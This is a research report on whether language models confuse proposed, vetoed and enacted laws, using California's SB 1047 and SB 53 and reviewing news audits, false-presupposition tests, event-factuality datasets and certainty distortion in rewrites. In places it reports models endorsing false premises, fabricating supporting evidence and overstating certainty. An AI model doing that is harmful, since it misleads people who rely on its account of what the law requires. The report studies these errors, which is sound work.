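# Measuring whether language models confuse proposed, rejected and enacted states of the world

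## What are the possible states, and what counts as confusing them?

A large language model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text and uses them to produce text, including answers to questions. Much of the text it learns from describes things that did not exist when it was written. Reporters cover a bill from the day a legislator introduces it. Engineers may circulate a draft standard for years before publishing it, and companies announce drugs and other products long before anyone can buy them. Many of these plans are never carried out. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) counted 694 AI-related bills in 45 US states that year, of which 90 had become law.

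A claim about a bill involves both the bill's content and its status. The content is what the bill would do, including whom it covers, what they would have to publish and what the penalties are. The status is where the bill stands in the legislative process on a given date. A model can describe the content accurately and still be wrong about whether anyone has to obey it, which makes its answer useless to a company that wants to know its legal duties.

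### The states

A measure starts as proposed. It may then pass at one stage, for example when one chamber of a legislature approves it and the other has yet to vote. It is rejected if a person or body with the power to refuse it does so, as when a governor or president vetoes it. It lapses if it ends without any vote or decision, usually because the legislature's term runs out, and it is withdrawn if its sponsor takes it back. It is enacted when it is formally adopted, and in force if it has legal effect on the date in question. A newer version may later supersede it, or the legislature may repeal it.

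Standards, drugs and products go through something similar, and "enacted" can stretch to cover a published standard, an approved drug or a released product.

| State | Bill | Technical standard | Drug | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A legislator introduces it | A working group circulates a draft | The developer is running trials | The company announces it |
| Passed at one stage | One chamber passes it, or both do and the governor has yet to sign | A committee approves the draft and the final ballot is still to come | Early trials succeed and later ones are under way | Selected users have a test version |
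| Rejected | A chamber votes it down or the governor vetoes it | The final ballot fails | The regulator refuses approval | A regulator refuses a permit it needs |
| Lapsed | The legislature's term ends first | The draft expires | Trials stop and no application follows | The promised date passes and nothing appears |
| Withdrawn | The sponsor pulls it | The group drops the draft | The company takes back its application | The company cancels it |
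| Enacted | The governor signs it | The standards body publishes it | The regulator approves it | The company releases it |
| In force | Its effective date has come | It is the current edition | Doctors may prescribe it | Customers can use it |
| Superseded | A later act replaces it | A new edition replaces it | New approved labeling replaces the old | A new version replaces it |
| Repealed | The legislature ends it | The body retires it without a replacement | The regulator revokes approval | The company discontinues it |

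The table fits some cases only loosely. Most standards bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them, so "in force" means less for a standard than for a statute. The everyday vocabulary is also unreliable. Standards bodies "withdraw" published standards and manufacturers "withdraw" drugs from the market, and both belong in the bottom row of the table because they come after adoption. "Passed" is even less reliable, because it can refer either to the legislature's vote, after which a bill may still never become law, or to the governor's signature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a tracker's page on a California bill, lists the status as "Passed on September 29 2025", the day the governor signed it. The legislature had finished voting on September 13.

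Trackers also merge states. GovBuddy's *AB 1047* (2026) labels a minor California vehicle bill "Failed". The bill's last recorded action was "Died at Desk", which means it lapsed, but the same label elsewhere can mean a veto. MIT's analysis of AI governance documents uses only the categories enacted, defunct and proposed.

The distinction between enacted and in force needs the most care, because people may not have to comply with an enacted law on a particular day, and the gap can last for years. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists AB 1405 among California's current laws, but the mandatory registry of AI auditors it sets up doesn't start until 2029. An effective date can also change after a law is enacted. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) explains that the California AI Transparency Act was due to take effect in January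 2026 until the governor signed a second bill delaying it. Courts can also block enforcement, as MultiState reported a federal judge did within weeks of the signing of a California law on political deepfakes.

### Two California bills

It is easy to mistake the status of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, for example, because both bills concern frontier models (the largest and most capable AI systems) and State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

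Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to Moses's summary, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, and to carry out safety testing and yearly outside audits. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21 and the Assembly approved an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9, on August 29 according to the Tech Policy Press tracker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in a message dated September 29, 2024, printed in the official record, the California State Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2024). He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

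After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. LegiScan's history shows that the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, the Assembly passed an amended text 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day. The governor approved the bill on September 29, 2025, and it was filed with the Secretary of State the same day as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gives the same approval date.

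SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most provisions took effect on January 1, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025), but the plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, takes effect only if the legislature funds it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats many details as still open in November 2026, including which companies the rules should cover and how the state should sort incident reports.

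The two bills share an author, a subject, a governor and a calendar date, September 29, one year apart. Their wording does little to distinguish them. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, contains the line "The people of the State of California do enact as follows", and so does SB 53. The official copy of SB 53, which is law, opens with a summary of what "this bill would" do. A reader or model that relied on the verbs would mistake SB 1047 for law and SB 53 for a proposal.

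Bill numbers can also be ambiguous, because California reuses them every session. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025) lists an SB 53 from 2009 about tobacco settlement money, which was also enacted. A good question therefore gives the session as well as the number. A bill's content also depends on the version. The August 2024 amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and SB 53 went through seven rounds of amendment before its final votes.

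Each question also needs an as-of date, the date for which its answer should be correct. For example, the answer to "Is SB 53 law?" was no on June 1, 2025, since only the Senate had passed it. On September 20 it was still no, although both chambers had finished voting. On November 1 it was yes, but most duties had not yet begun. By February 2026 those duties applied. Without a date, the question has no single correct answer, and a grader would be marking a model down for picking the wrong month. Rejections have the same problem. On October 8, 2024, the Senate's file still listed SB 1047 as open to a veto override, which needed 27 votes in that chamber. The bill was dead in practice, but the procedure was not quite over.

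### The errors

False enactment means presenting something as enacted when it was only proposed, was rejected, or lapsed. Missed enactment means presenting something enacted as still pending or as rejected. A stale status is one that was correct earlier but is wrong on the as-of date.

Suppose a model is asked what became of SB 1047 (2023–24 session) and SB 53 (2025–26 session), as of December 1, 2026. The answers below show a correct reply and the ways a reply can be wrong.

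| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and it never became law. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it has been in force since January 1, 2026. |
| False enactment | Under SB 1047, developers of the most powerful models in California must be able to shut them down promptly. |
| Missed enactment | Newsom vetoed SB 53, so large developers have no duty to publish a safety framework. |
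| Stale status | Newsom has signed SB 53, but its main requirements do not apply until January 2026. |
| Invented law | The California Model Licensing Act of 2025 requires every AI developer to hold a state license. |

The false enactment never uses the word "enacted". It describes the bill's content correctly but in the present tense, with "must" where "would have had to" is correct. Most such errors would probably look like this in practice, and a search for explicit claims that a bill is law would miss them.

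Staleness can overlap with missed enactment. "SB 53 is awaiting the governor's signature" was true in late September 2025, but on December 1, 2026 it is both stale and a missed enactment. Staleness cannot overlap with false enactment, because calling a measure enacted was never correct if nobody ever adopted it. Treating a repealed law as current is stale status, since the measure was once law.

Some mistakes fall outside all three definitions. For example, an answer in November 2025 that SB 53 already bound developers would have been right that the law had been enacted but wrong that its duties were in force. The answer would not have been stale either, because those duties had never been in force.

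The licensing act in the table is a different kind of failure, often called hallucination or fabrication. The act does not exist, so a search for its name should turn up nothing. A search for the name does not expose false enactment, because the bill is real. Someone who looks up SB 1047 will find its author, full text and recorded votes, and the content will match what the model wrote. Only the status is wrong, and the reader has to check the end of the bill's history to see that.

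### Memory, supplied text and search

A model can answer a status question in different ways, and the same wrong answer can have different causes.

A model may answer from memory, using only what it learned in training. Its training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This date is imprecise because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards, so the data includes little about the last weeks before the cutoff. A model with a cutoff in mid-September 2025 could have learned that SB 53 had passed both chambers, but not that it was later signed. If asked about the bill in December 2026, the model can at best give the last status it learned and the date of that status.

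An early training cutoff excuses missed enactment and stale status better than it excuses false enactment. SB 1047 never became law, so "SB 1047 is law" is false whatever the cutoff date. A model whose training data stopped in early September 2024 might have predicted that the governor would sign the bill, but it would then be presenting a bad prediction as fact. If the training data covers the veto, missing news doesn't explain the error.

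A model may instead answer from a supplied text, such as an article that the user pastes in, which depends more on reading than on memory. On September 15, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described SB 947, which "would prohibit" employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. The legislature had passed the bill and the governor had not yet decided. From that article alone, a model can report the bill's status on September 15 but not in December. If asked about December, it should say that the article does not give the bill's status then. The final text of SB 1047 contains even less information about its status. It predates the veto, so a model cannot tell from it whether the bill became law.

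The remaining way is to search. The model, or the software around it, looks for pages, picks some and reads them, so it can fail at choosing as well as at reading. Whether California can order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system was a hard question in late November 2026, because a search could find a bill, an executive order and a proposal on shutdown, none of which gave the state that power. The bill, SB 1047, had been vetoed. The executive order of September 18, 2026 told state agencies to develop recommendations on kill switches, as Moses notes. On November 18, Newsom proposed giving the state emergency shutdown authority, as *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported the next day.

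Even a page about the right bill can mislead a model. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the current status as "Failed", but the last recorded action, directly beneath it and dated September 29, 2024, is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending." A model that repeats the second line without its date will report that the veto is still under consideration, years after the bill failed.

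## How often do AI assistants present proposals as fact in ordinary use?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI assistants describe a pending or failed bill as law. The closest evidence comes from audits, in which people ask an assistant a set of questions and grade the answers. Several organizations have audited answers about news, voting and public policy, and some of the mistakes they found closely resemble false enactment. But their totals combine status errors with other mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use remains unknown.

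### The EBU and BBC audit

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest audits. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't add. Broadcasters could also ask their own questions, bringing the total to 3,113, but the main figures come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

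Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

Sourcing was the most common of these problems, affecting 31% of answers, so an answer that got every fact right but linked to the wrong page could count toward the 45%. The accuracy figure is more relevant to status. 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mainly because of its sourcing.

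### Out-of-date answers and wrong chronology

The toolkit sorts the errors into 38 types. Two of them, out-of-date information and wrong chronology, come close to errors of status.

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. These errors involve outdated information about the status of people rather than laws.

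Copilot's answer about NATO is closer to the case of a bill. It said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, although Sweden had joined in 2024. Copilot had accurately repeated a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, published while Sweden's membership was pending. The answer was therefore stale and, in the broad sense, a missed enactment. In another answer, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

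The EBU found that some assistants misreported even up-to-date sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. This could easily happen with a bill, because articles written at different stages describe the same provisions.

In the EBU toolkit, wrong chronology covers putting events in the wrong order, confusing two editions of the same event (such as two general elections), treating a past event as still to come, and claiming that a future event has already happened. The last of these is the toolkit's closest match to false enactment, and the toolkit illustrates it with a hypothetical example about the 2028 US election.

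The real answers it gives as examples show the opposite error, presenting events that had already happened as still to come. Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility months after he won the 2024 election. Copilot wrote in June 2025 that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", when they were already back.

The EBU's examples are weak evidence that assistants give outdated information more often than they report changes too early, because the EBU chose them as illustrations and many of the questions were about things that had already happened. Asking who the pope is, for example, gives an assistant little chance to announce something too early. Also, only some false enactments are errors of timing. SB 1047 was never going to become law after its veto, so calling it law isn't premature in the way that calling a pending bill law is.

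### Mistakes about the law

Some of the errors in the audit concerned the law. When asked about disposable vapes, Gemini said that it would be illegal to buy them, but the change made it illegal to sell or supply them. Gemini was wrong about the content of the rule, specifically whom it would bind. By the EBU's account, Gemini described the ban as still to come, and the EBU's own correction did too.

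Perplexity's answer about surrogacy in Czechia comes closer to false enactment. It stated that surrogacy "is prohibited by law", although Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it. The answer would be a false enactment if Perplexity took this from a proposed ban, but an invented law if no such proposal existed. The EBU toolkit lists it under "inaccurate scope or generalization", which doesn't distinguish between the two.

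The toolkit has no category for status, so reviewers could record false enactments under several different labels. Suppose an assistant tells a user that SB 1047, a vetoed bill, requires developers to be able to shut their models down. A reviewer might call this a fabricated fact. If the assistant had cited an article that reported the veto, the reviewer might call it a failure to represent the source. If the claim came from an article published before the veto, the reviewer might blame an out-of-date source. All three labels are reasonable, so the total for any one of them would not give the number of false enactments.

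The headline figures don't isolate this error either. The EBU's press release (2025) describes the 20% as "major accuracy issues, including hallucinated details and outdated information", which combines different kinds of error. At most, about 540 of the 2,709 answers presented a proposal as enacted in a way that journalists noticed and rated as significant. The true number in that sample could be close to zero, because few of the questions gave an assistant any reason to mention a bill.

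One shared question, "Is Türkiye in the EU?", did depend on the difference between a candidate for membership, which Türkiye is, and a member. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 18% of the answers, one of the lower figures for any question. That percentage isn't the share of answers that called Türkiye a member. The errors in answers to this question included an altered quotation from the European Parliament and an EU policy that ChatGPT had made up.

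A useful rate would instead measure how often the error occurs among answers to questions about measures that were pending, rejected or lapsed. Estimating how often users encounter the error would also require knowing how often they ask about such measures.

### Audits since 2025

The EBU does not appear to have repeated its study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still used the October 2025 figures. The study's one comparison over time covers answers reviewed by BBC journalists. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in 2025. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The EBU treats the comparison as a sign of direction only, because the rounds covered just 362 and 237 answers and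 the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time.

Other organizations have run audits since, mostly on narrower subjects. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked answers to 22 of the questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Some also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact scores "timeliness" as a separate criterion, which would catch an answer that gives a policy's outdated status but not necessarily one that presents a proposal as already enacted.

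Two American audits of AI answers to voting questions reached very different results. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in late 2025, and 0% for both in a second round in early 2026. Many of the error-free answers were incomplete. In November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the US radio network NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

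The NPR story drew on a study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the story, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, and ChatGPT's about one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

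ChatGPT was in both studies, with error rates of 0% and roughly 10% in the same year. The questions were different, and "verifiable factual errors" may be a narrower standard than "outdated or inaccurate". An error rate from one audit is a poor guide to performance on other questions, even on the same subject, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for bills. Tests of whether models know which statutes are in force are closer to the subject, but they too measure something broader than whether a model presents a proposal as enacted law.

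### Questions that assume the bill passed

A user who asks "What fines does SB 1047 impose?" wrongly assumes that the bill became law. The assistant should point out that it didn't. If the assistant only lists the penalties in the bill's text, it confirms the mistake, even without saying that the bill passed. Researchers call an assumption built into a question a presupposition. They have tested how models handle false presuppositions, but apparently not with questions about failed bills.

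In an early legal test, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with questions about dissenting opinions that judges had never written, and about the year in which the US Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it never overruled. Any answer that accepted the false premise counted as a hallucination. The models often accepted it, more often for the overrulings than for the dissents.

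The overruling question is about status, but the model makes the reverse of the usual error by treating law still in force as if it had been overruled. The often-quoted rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 come from a different part of the study, which asked ordinary questions about real cases. All four models are now several generations old.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested newer models as they stood in December 2025. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests that assumed the claim more and more firmly. If the claim were that SB 1047 is law, the first request would ask neutrally whether it is. The second would suggest that it probably is, and the third would ask a question that treats this as established fact. The fourth would request an article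 based on the claim, and the fifth would demand one with citations.

Another language model labeled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its labels closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of about 400 responses. The researchers also compared models with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The table gives the share of responses that disagreed with a false claim, averaged over the five versions.

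| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Even with reasoning on, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged. For the most demanding version of the request, the range was 37% to 70%. These figures include neutral responses as well as agreement, so they overstate how often a model endorsed a false claim.

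The effect of wording matters for bills because people often ask assistants to write documents. "Write a memo on our duties under SB 1047" is much closer to the stronger requests in the experiment than to "Is SB 1047 law?" An audit that asked only the neutral question could therefore miss many of the errors that occur at work. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always in response to the two strongest kinds of request.

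It is hard to say whether failed bills would produce higher or lower rates. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of questions whose false premises take several steps to detect, reports that recent models easily handle the simpler false-premise questions that troubled earlier models. A question about a famous veto might be one of the simpler ones, but a question about an obscure bill that died in committee probably wouldn't be, because a model's training data could cover the bill's provisions well and barely mention that it failed.

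Teaching models to reject more premises would not necessarily help. Llama 2 looked excellent on the false legal premises in the test by Dahl and colleagues, but it often rejected them by denying that a real case or judge existed. The EBU found a similar error in answers to ordinary news questions. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. If a model similarly denied that SB 53 had been enacted, it would leave an AI developer unaware of its legal duties.

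## Can a model read status from a text, and keep it when rewriting?

A model that uses a news article to answer a user's question about a bill has to tell from the wording what has happened and what is still only proposed. If it summarizes or rewrites the article, it also has to express the same status in new words. Researchers have tested both skills, but mostly on news stories, scientific papers and medical reports.

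### Event factuality

Research on reading status from text began well before chatbots, under the name event factuality, which means whether a text presents an event as having happened, as possible, or as not having happened. *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, by Saurí and Pustejovsky, describes factuality with two scales. Polarity is whether the writer presents the event as happening or not happening. Certainty is how sure the writer is, and its levels are certain (CT), probable (PR) and possible (PS). A label combines the two, so CT+ means the event certainly happened or will happen, and PS− means it possibly did not. Uu covers events whose outcome the writer does not know or takes no position on.

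The labels record what a writer claims, which may be false. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a governor has signed a bill, the signing is still labeled CT+.

Sauri and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank 1.0*, published a collection of 208 news documents with labels of this kind. A single sentence can contain several events with different labels, as in this invented example:

> The Senate passed a bill that would ban disposable vapes, the Assembly has not voted on it, and Senator Lee said that the governor may sign it.

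| Event | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| passed | CT+ | The reporter states it as a fact |
| ban | Uu | The bill proposes a ban, and the reporter takes no position on whether it will happen |
| voted | CT− | The reporter states that it has not happened |
| said | CT+ | The reporter states it as a fact |
| sign | PS+ for Lee, Uu for the reporter | Lee considers it possible, and the reporter only passes on Lee's view |

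The signing has two labels because FactBank gives a separate label for each person whose view the sentence reports.

The label for "ban" follows from a rule in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008). An event that someone proposes, plans, promises or orders is Uu, not PS+. The test is whether the writer could go on to say either that the event happens or that it doesn't, without contradiction. "The bill would ban disposable vapes, and the ban began in January" makes sense, and so does "The bill would ban disposable vapes, but the Assembly rejected it." But a writer who states that foreigners could become hostages and then adds that this will never happen has contradicted the first statement, so that event is PS+. By this test, a reporter who writes "would ban" has given no opinion on how likely a ban is.

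A model that labeled every event correctly could still get a bill's status wrong. Saurí told annotators to judge each sentence without using the surrounding sentences or anything they knew about the world. Under this rule, the duties in SB 53's official "this bill would" summary are labeled Uu, although the bill is now law. The labels also don't distinguish a law that is enacted but not yet in force from one that is in force. An event in the future tense is labeled CT+ if the writer commits to it, so "the law will ban disposable vapes from January" gets the same label as "the law bans disposable vapes".

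Saurí and Pustejovsky point out that the same person may describe the same event differently on different dates. They include the date in their definition of a factuality judgment but leave it out of their working model, so the labels for a bill have no as-of date.

### How well models label events

The largest collection of such labels is *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which covers 112,276 events in 4,480 documents. It gives each event one of five labels, leaving out "probable". To save money, the team had GPT-3.5 pick out the training events that had clearly happened. People labeled the rest, including every test event.

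Nearly 94% of the events are CT+, so a model that always answered "it happened" would almost always be right. The researchers therefore gave each class its own F1 score, from 0 to 100, and averaged the five scores with equal weight. F1 combines precision (the share of events the model put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of events belonging in that class that the model found). Always answering CT+ would score only about 19 on this average.

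The table compares DMBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on MAVEN-Fact, with GPT-4, which received five worked examples and step-by-step instructions.

| Class | Share of events | DMBERT (F1) | GPT-4 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ (happened) | 93.7% | 96.3 | 94.5 |
| CT− (did not happen) | 2.1% | 60.0 | 42.6 |
| PS+ (possibly happened) | 3.5% | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| PS− (possibly did not happen) | 0.5% | 30.7 | 21.6 |
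| Uu (open) | 0.3% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Average | | 47.6 | 42.8 |

DMBERT had the highest average of any model tested, but it found only 37.5% of the PS+ events, while GPT-4 found 58.6%. GPT-3.5 recognized only 53% of the events that had happened, and its average was no better than that of a model that always answers CT+. The step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 but made GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B worse. Li and colleagues ran the large models on only 2,000 events, so the scores for the rare classes are rough.

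FactBank's rules label a proposed ban Uu. About a third of FactBank's labels are Uu, probably in large part because the reporter gets a separate label for whatever other people claim. MAVEN-Fact has only 323 Uu events, and no model scored above 9 on them, so a high average on MAVEN-Fact would be weak evidence that a model can read "the bill would ban" correctly.

The researchers also asked models to identify the words that conveyed an event's factuality, such as "may". GPT-4 was much worse at this than at choosing the label, with average F1 scores of 19.5 and 42.5 respectively on the three classes where such words exist.

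In a smaller experiment in the same paper, closer to what users do, Li and colleagues chose events that the text did not present as facts and, with GPT-4's help, wrote 450 yes-or-no questions that a careless reader would get wrong. One document mentioned a bombing and claims that a bus company had faced threats for refusing to pay protection money. The militants accused of the bombing denied those claims. The question was whether the bombing had occurred because the company refused to pay, and the correct answer was no. GPT-4 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. It reached 94.4% when the researchers added factuality labels predicted by DMRoBERTa, another small trained model, to the prompt, and 97.8% when they added the correct labels. The text already contained everything needed to answer, so many of GPT-4's mistakes came from misjudging whether an event had happened.

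GPT-4 is now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published MAVEN-Fact scores for models from 2025 or 2026, which would probably do better.

One newer dataset does come from a legislature. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) labeled 4,987 Hebrew sentences from debates and committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Besides FactBank-style labels, they recorded the type of each claim, with separate types for predictions and for "current laws or rules of operation". That is close to the difference between a bill and a law. But they tested models only on judging whether a claim was worth fact-checking. GPT models did poorly, and Hebrew models trained on the labels did much better.

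People also find such sentences hard to label. Three annotators labelled the same 100 Knesset sentences and agreed on which claims each one contained in only 65 cases.

### Certainty in rewritten text

A model that reads a sentence correctly may still change its meaning when rewriting it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such change, called certainty distortion, in which a rewrite that should preserve the meaning expresses more or less certainty than the original. For example, a model might turn "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" into "X causes Y".

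If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one example is δ = c(rewrite) − c(original). The distortion rate is the share of examples in which δ is not zero. The researchers also count increases and decreases separately. A rate of 40% means that 40% of rewrites changed the certainty, but some of those changes may be much smaller than turning a possibility into a fact.

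The researchers compared c indirectly. They gave each pair of texts to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, without telling it which was the original, and asked which one stated the main finding with greater certainty. It answered on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They asked twice, swapping the order of the texts, and counted a pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

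To check this judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the group's average than a typical person's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for a human rater on a question that people do not answer very consistently.

The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the original sentence's certainty.

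| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both the scientific sentences and the X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the X-ray reports, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

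The effect was larger on cautious sentences than on average. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of between 50% and 75% of the most tentatively worded scientific findings.

News style increased distortion for every model. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", which state a finding without a hedge. The same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the news versions that journalists had written about the same findings. Belem and colleagues warn that this comparison is loose, because the journalists had other aims and may have had more information.

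Larger models did not solve the problem. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of findings in only 15.1% of cases and lowered it about twice as often. The bias towards certainty is common, but some recent models lower certainty more often than they raise it. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

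The researchers also tested models on whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 X-ray reports. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the claims. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because the judge first had to match each claim to its counterpart in the rewrite, and the researchers had not checked that step against human ratings.

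### Repeated rewriting, prompts and settings

Text is often rewritten several times before anyone reads it, so Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. With X-ray reports, the change kept growing, always towards greater certainty. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds.

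A possible reason is that the X-ray reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more of them to remove. The researchers did not establish this as the cause.

The researchers added three instructions to the original prompt, telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the source text. Together these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The instruction about certainty left increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced. But about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty, so the instructions gave users little assurance that any particular sentence would be rewritten correctly.

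The researchers also tried greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word instead of choosing with some randomness. People often use it for predictable output. It increased distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were towards certainty.

### Summaries of research

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured a related change, in which a summary makes a broader claim than the original. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

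They looked for three ways a summary might broaden a finding. It might drop a limit on who or what the finding covered, so that a result about particular patients became one about patients in general. It might also change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine did. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not" significantly increase them, which turns a result about the people in one trial into a claim about coffee drinkers in general.

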